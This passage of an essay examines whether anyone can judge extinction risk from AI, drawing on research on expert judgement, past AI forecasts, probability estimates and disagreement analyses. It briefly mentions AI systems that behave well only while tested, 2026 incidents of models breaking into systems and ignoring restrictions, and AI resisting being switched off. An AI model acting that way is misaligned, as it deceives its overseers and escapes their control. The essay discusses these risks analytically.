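Companies can also have a financial motive to raise alarm, since describing a product as powerful enough to endanger humanity tells investors that it is very powerful. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and a researcher would be unlikely to promote his employer by resigning and accusing it of recklessness shortly before it sold shares to the public. The suspicion is more reasonable when executives issue warnings but keep competing to build AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers to watch what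 technology companies pay their lobbyists to do, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company may fear extinction and still dislike a particular law, so lobbying against audits doesn't prove that its warnings are insincere, but it does suggest that the fear is a limited guide to the company's conduct.

Loyalty affects what people say in public more than what they believe. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, and if Coxon is right about executives, official statements understate the worry inside the companies. But the wish to fit in can also make people sound more worried at a company than they would at a university. Researchers at leading AI companies told Field's team that their managers encourage discussion of runaway AI progress. According to the same interviews, someone who raises the subject at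 a university may look like "a bit of a crackpot" or fear for their funding.

Confident people of both kinds get more publicity, and safety organisations need donors who believe in the danger. Gowers tried to address such suspicions by listing his connections. He has contacts at OpenAI and gets early, free access to its models, but the company has never paid him. The list is helpful, but a list of connections could not include the motive he described a month later. For a long time he avoided reading about extinction risk because he was afraid of what he would owe other people if he came to believe in it. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he thought there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years and wasn't making a great effort to prevent it.

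## Whether anyone is an expert on extinction risk from AI

People who rank experts by citations, knowledge or past forecasts assume that some of those experts can judge extinction risk better than others. Research on expert judgement gives a reason to doubt this. The objection has three steps:

1. People become reliable judges of a subject only if it follows regular patterns and they often find out whether they were right.
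2. AI has never caused human extinction, so the subject offers neither patterns nor feedback.
3. Nobody is therefore an expert on it, no group's opinion deserves deference, and a correlation between credibility and concern carries no information about the danger.

There is strong evidence that people need feedback to become reliable judges, but it doesn't show that no one is an expert on extinction risk from AI. An argument that AI will cause extinction depends on several claims, and people can get feedback on some of them.

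### When experts are reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The situation has to contain signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs. The two had expected to disagree about experts but ended up mostly agreeing. Kahneman was known for showing how often intuitive judgement fails, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works.

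Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers have no such signs to learn, because any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have changed it.

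People can feel as confident without skill as with it, and feedback can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Feedback could similarly mislead AI researchers if a system behaved well only while people were testing it.

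*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they studied different kinds of work. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau found skill in astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal, and that neither professionals nor the people who consult them can easily see where the skill ends. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced.

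Machine-learning researchers seem to be in the same position. They often learn within days whether a change to a model's training has improved it, but they get no comparable feedback on how far more capable models would affect the world.

The evidence closest to the question of extinction comes from Tetlock, who later studied superforecasters. He collected long-term political and economic forecasts from highly educated, experienced experts, and their political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of the task rather than to any failing of the experts. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

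This research supports the objection, with two qualifications. First, the superforecasters' results show that some people forecast politics better than others over a year or two, so the difficulty depends on how far ahead people look. Second, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without feedback on that eclipse, using a theory tested on many other observations. So reliable judgement needs either feedback on the judgements or a well-tested theory to derive them from.

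### Past predictions about AI

If AI researchers could foresee where their field was going, one might expect their old predictions to show it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a usable date for AI comparable to a human. The dates varied widely, and the most common prediction was that such AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everybody else's, and concluded that nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive.

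The comparison with everybody else was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore counted as experts for some of their predictions and non-experts for the rest. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures from an edited version of the data:

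| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. AI researchers expected AI sooner than the "others" did, which could mean that they knew more or that people who expect AI soon tend to work on it. The figures don't show which group was right. A prediction of 15 to 25 years made in 2010 refers to 2025 to 2035, so some of the predictions can't be judged yet. This work therefore doesn't prove that AI researchers know no more than laypeople, nor does the correction prove that they know more.

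Predictions of when AI will arrive still show other signs of unreliability. AI Impacts points out that they differ by about a century, so many of them must be badly wrong. Except for the very earliest, older predictions also look much like recent ones, which suggests that evidence gathered in between had little effect on them.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeats the faulty comparison, but its case studies don't depend on it. One compares the founders of AI research with an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who much later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The founders planned a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and thought a small group could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that the field was heading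 for trouble. By any reasonable measure of credibility, the founders should have been the better guides, but for decades Dreyfus was closer to the truth. AI systems now use language very well, so who seems to have been right also depends on the date of the judgment.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined an early version of instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008. They thought it worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen.

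### Three ways to justify a probability

Predicting when AI will arrive is a different task from predicting whether it will kill everyone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar cases, deriving it from a theory, or citing a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

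Insurers set premiums using the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a similar point about extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the systems people fear.

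A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's energy to how often such impacts occur and how much damage they do. Scientists can therefore estimate the risk from asteroids much larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will manage it.

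The remaining way to judge expertise is by a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule.

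Those numbers are so large partly because of the set-up. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, though that is still a very long record.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven answered Grace's 2023 questionnaire and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Without a stated mechanism, one respondent may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of machines that prevent people from switching them off, and no one can check the reasoning behind either answer. Dietterich, who declined to take part, doubted that most respondents had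 carefully analysed the risk.

One version of Grace's question named a broad mechanism, the loss of human control, and respondents gave higher answers to it than to the versions that didn't. Van Erven's complaint is therefore a good reason to distrust the figures, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

### Guesses and decisions

Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She admits there is little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them.

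Even rough guesses about extinction risk are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it, because they only have to show that many researchers don't feel sure that AI is safe.

Governments also can't avoid guessing. Whether they speed up a technology or restrict it, they are acting on a guess about whether its benefits will outweigh its harms. Grace thinks that when nobody has a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

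This reply is less convincing. A minister's guess about what a large neural network might do is probably worse than a researcher's, but the minister may know more about how governments behave in a crisis. And averaging many answers removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most AI researchers entered the field because they believe AI will transform the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, surveying more of them won't correct for that belief.

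Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify, but not to people making such forecasts or companies using them privately. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities at least make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. That is true of progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone who has predicted several milestones correctly will probably do well on the next ones, although they warn that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to AI's effects on the world.

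### Which parts of the question give feedback

If people can learn to forecast AI progress, then part of the argument for extinction is open to testing. The rest of it draws on other kinds of expertise. Some people know how to build AI systems, some can predict technical progress, some analyse how complicated systems fail, and some study how companies, governments and the public respond to danger. A typical argument for extinction needs all of them:

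| Step in the argument | Who knows most about it | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | People who build AI or forecast its progress | Frequent, as predictions about new abilities come due |
| It pursues goals that nobody intended | People who build and test AI | Partial, from the behaviour of existing models |
| People can't correct it or switch it off | Analysts of accidents and security failures | Partial, from accidents and attacks on a smaller scale |
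| Companies and governments don't stop it in time | Scholars of politics, business and regulation | Slow, from responses to other dangers |
| The result is the death of everyone | Analysts of catastrophic risk | None |

Superforecasters now expect faster progress because they did badly on earlier questions about AI capabilities. People have also begun to see how models behave outside the laboratory, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems. Such incidents can show that a model will ignore a restriction, but not whether a much more capable model would do so in a way that nobody could reverse.

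An expert on one step is still guessing about the others. Suppose a researcher knows the right probability for one of the five steps, but each of the other four estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The product of all five could then be wrong by a factor of 16. For a layperson whose five estimates could all be off by a factor of two, it could be wrong by a factor of 32. The researcher knows more, but not nearly enough to settle whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

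It makes more sense to decide how much to trust experts on each step of the argument separately. People who have forecast AI progress well are worth listening to about how soon very capable systems will arrive, even if their estimates of extinction risk deserve little weight. It is therefore too strong to claim that we can learn nothing about the danger from experts' credibility. We may learn little by comparing credibility with overall concern, but comparing it with opinions about a single step could be informative if the measure of credibility fitted that step.

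### Where the two sides disagree

Such comparisons would be most useful on the steps that people dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for these steps in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break what guests said between 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and supporting premises. On extinction, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other.

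For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If every kind of premise were equally likely to cause trouble, the two columns below would match:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
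| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the small remainder concerned definitions. Causal claims and forecasts together accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. The two sides disagree about facts much less than one would expect from how often they mention facts.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are close to opposite ends of the range of estimates, but both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun also thinks that many good AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, as people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies that people would have no second chance after extinction.

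As AI develops, people will get some evidence about whether progress is gradual. It is much harder to test whether they could recover from a serious failure, because recovering from small failures doesn't show that they would recover from a large one. The most common optimistic argument in the interviews was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and the most common pessimistic one was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. People can check the optimistic argument against progress each year, but they can only partly test the pessimistic one before a superintelligence exists.

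Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and these comparisons cover only what they said on air. Another limitation is that language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. The broad result matches that of the 2023 project with sceptical and concerned forecasters, who also disagreed mainly about what would happen and why.

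### How a layperson could choose

Someone who can't judge these causal claims still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably prefer one of two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

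A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can sometimes see that one side answers every objection while the other ignores some. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of knowledge, but warns that a well-coached speaker can imitate it. In the AI debate, this evidence favours people who have argued about extinction for years, such as Yudkowsky, over eminent scientists who have rarely discussed it. Novices could also easily misjudge it, since they may not know, as Gowers found, that an objection that seems decisive was answered long ago.

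Counting the experts on each side is only useful if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose a scientist has a 60% chance of warning about AI if the danger is large and a 30% chance if it is small. A warning from this scientist doubles the odds that the danger is large. Now suppose that a student of the scientist repeats the warning 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The student's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of ten such students. Warnings from ten equally reliable scientists who judged the matter independently would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

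AI safety specialists read many of the same essays, and sceptics influence each other too, so an outsider can't assume that a long list of names on either side reflects many independent judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. If so, the number of people who state one is weak evidence that the risk is high.

Credentials are also a flawed guide to expertise on extinction risk. Goldman says that people who award qualifications look for mastery of the methods and beliefs that they themselves consider fundamental. A computer science professorship shows that someone knows how AI systems work, but shows hardly any knowledge of how governments would respond to a disaster. A fellowship in AI safety shows that someone has read more of the relevant work, but most of the people who award it already take extinction risk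 seriously.

An expert's interests can be easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evidence like this helps when only one expert has something to gain, but people on both sides of the AI dispute do. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

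Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People can already check predictions about AI passing a difficult exam or winning a mathematics competition. Nobody will ever be able to confirm a prediction of extinction, since nobody would survive it. Track records therefore help with the earlier steps of the argument but not with the last one, extinction itself.

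### Agreement as a test of expertise

When the evidence is this weak, people are tempted to decide who the experts are by looking at their estimates of the risk. Herd did this when he argued that superforecasters must have missed important points to get such low estimates. If a low estimate is enough to show that someone has missed something, then everyone who counts as understanding the problem will be worried, whether or not AI is dangerous.

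Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar from the other side when they say that nobody should defer to the AI safety community about AI safety, partly because its typical member holds a view that is "highly contested and in our view rather alarmist". If you discount people because they are alarmist, the people left will be calm. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons that aren't circular, such as the community's isolation and the kind of people who join it, which would count against its members even if they were all optimists.

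Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has mostly true beliefs about the main questions in a field. Identifying such an expert on extinction risk would require already knowing how dangerous AI is. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what other researchers think of them, but may still be wrong about the main questions. People can test for this weaker kind of expertise without knowing how dangerous AI is, for example by asking each side to explain the other's case.

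Both sides have experts in the weak sense, such as the forecasters in the 2023 project, who could summarise each other's arguments accurately. But these forecasters disagreed so much that a layperson can't decide which estimate to adopt just by knowing that someone is well informed.

### If nobody knows

If the objection holds and no one's opinion about extinction carries any information, hearing from the experts should not change anyone's estimate of the risk, whether that estimate was 5% or 0.1%. Neither the pessimism of Hinton and Bengio nor the calm of LeCun and most of MacDonald's experts would be a reason to revise it.

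Knowing nothing about AI doesn't justify any particular estimate of the risk either. If "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" are treated as equally likely, the risk is 50%. If survival is divided into "people stay in control" and "people survive but lose control", and all three outcomes are treated as equally likely, the risk is 33%. Further divisions would give many other answers without anybody having learned anything about AI.

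A very low estimate of extinction risk also needs support. Narayanan and Kapoor compare extinction estimates to an unexplained prediction that aliens will land within ten years. People are right to dismiss that prediction because they have other reasons to think a landing is very unlikely. They would need similar reasons to dismiss extinction from AI, and the lack of a good method for estimating the risk doesn't make it unlikely.

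Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it. They explain that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, and nobody is proposing restrictions on the grounds that the risk is low. This is a reasonable principle about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

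Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that people who distrust forecasts about extinction should be just as unsure about what restrictions would do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts that but thinks the policies should also do good if the risk is high. A complete ban on advanced AI would fail the first test, and leaving the companies to themselves would fail the second.
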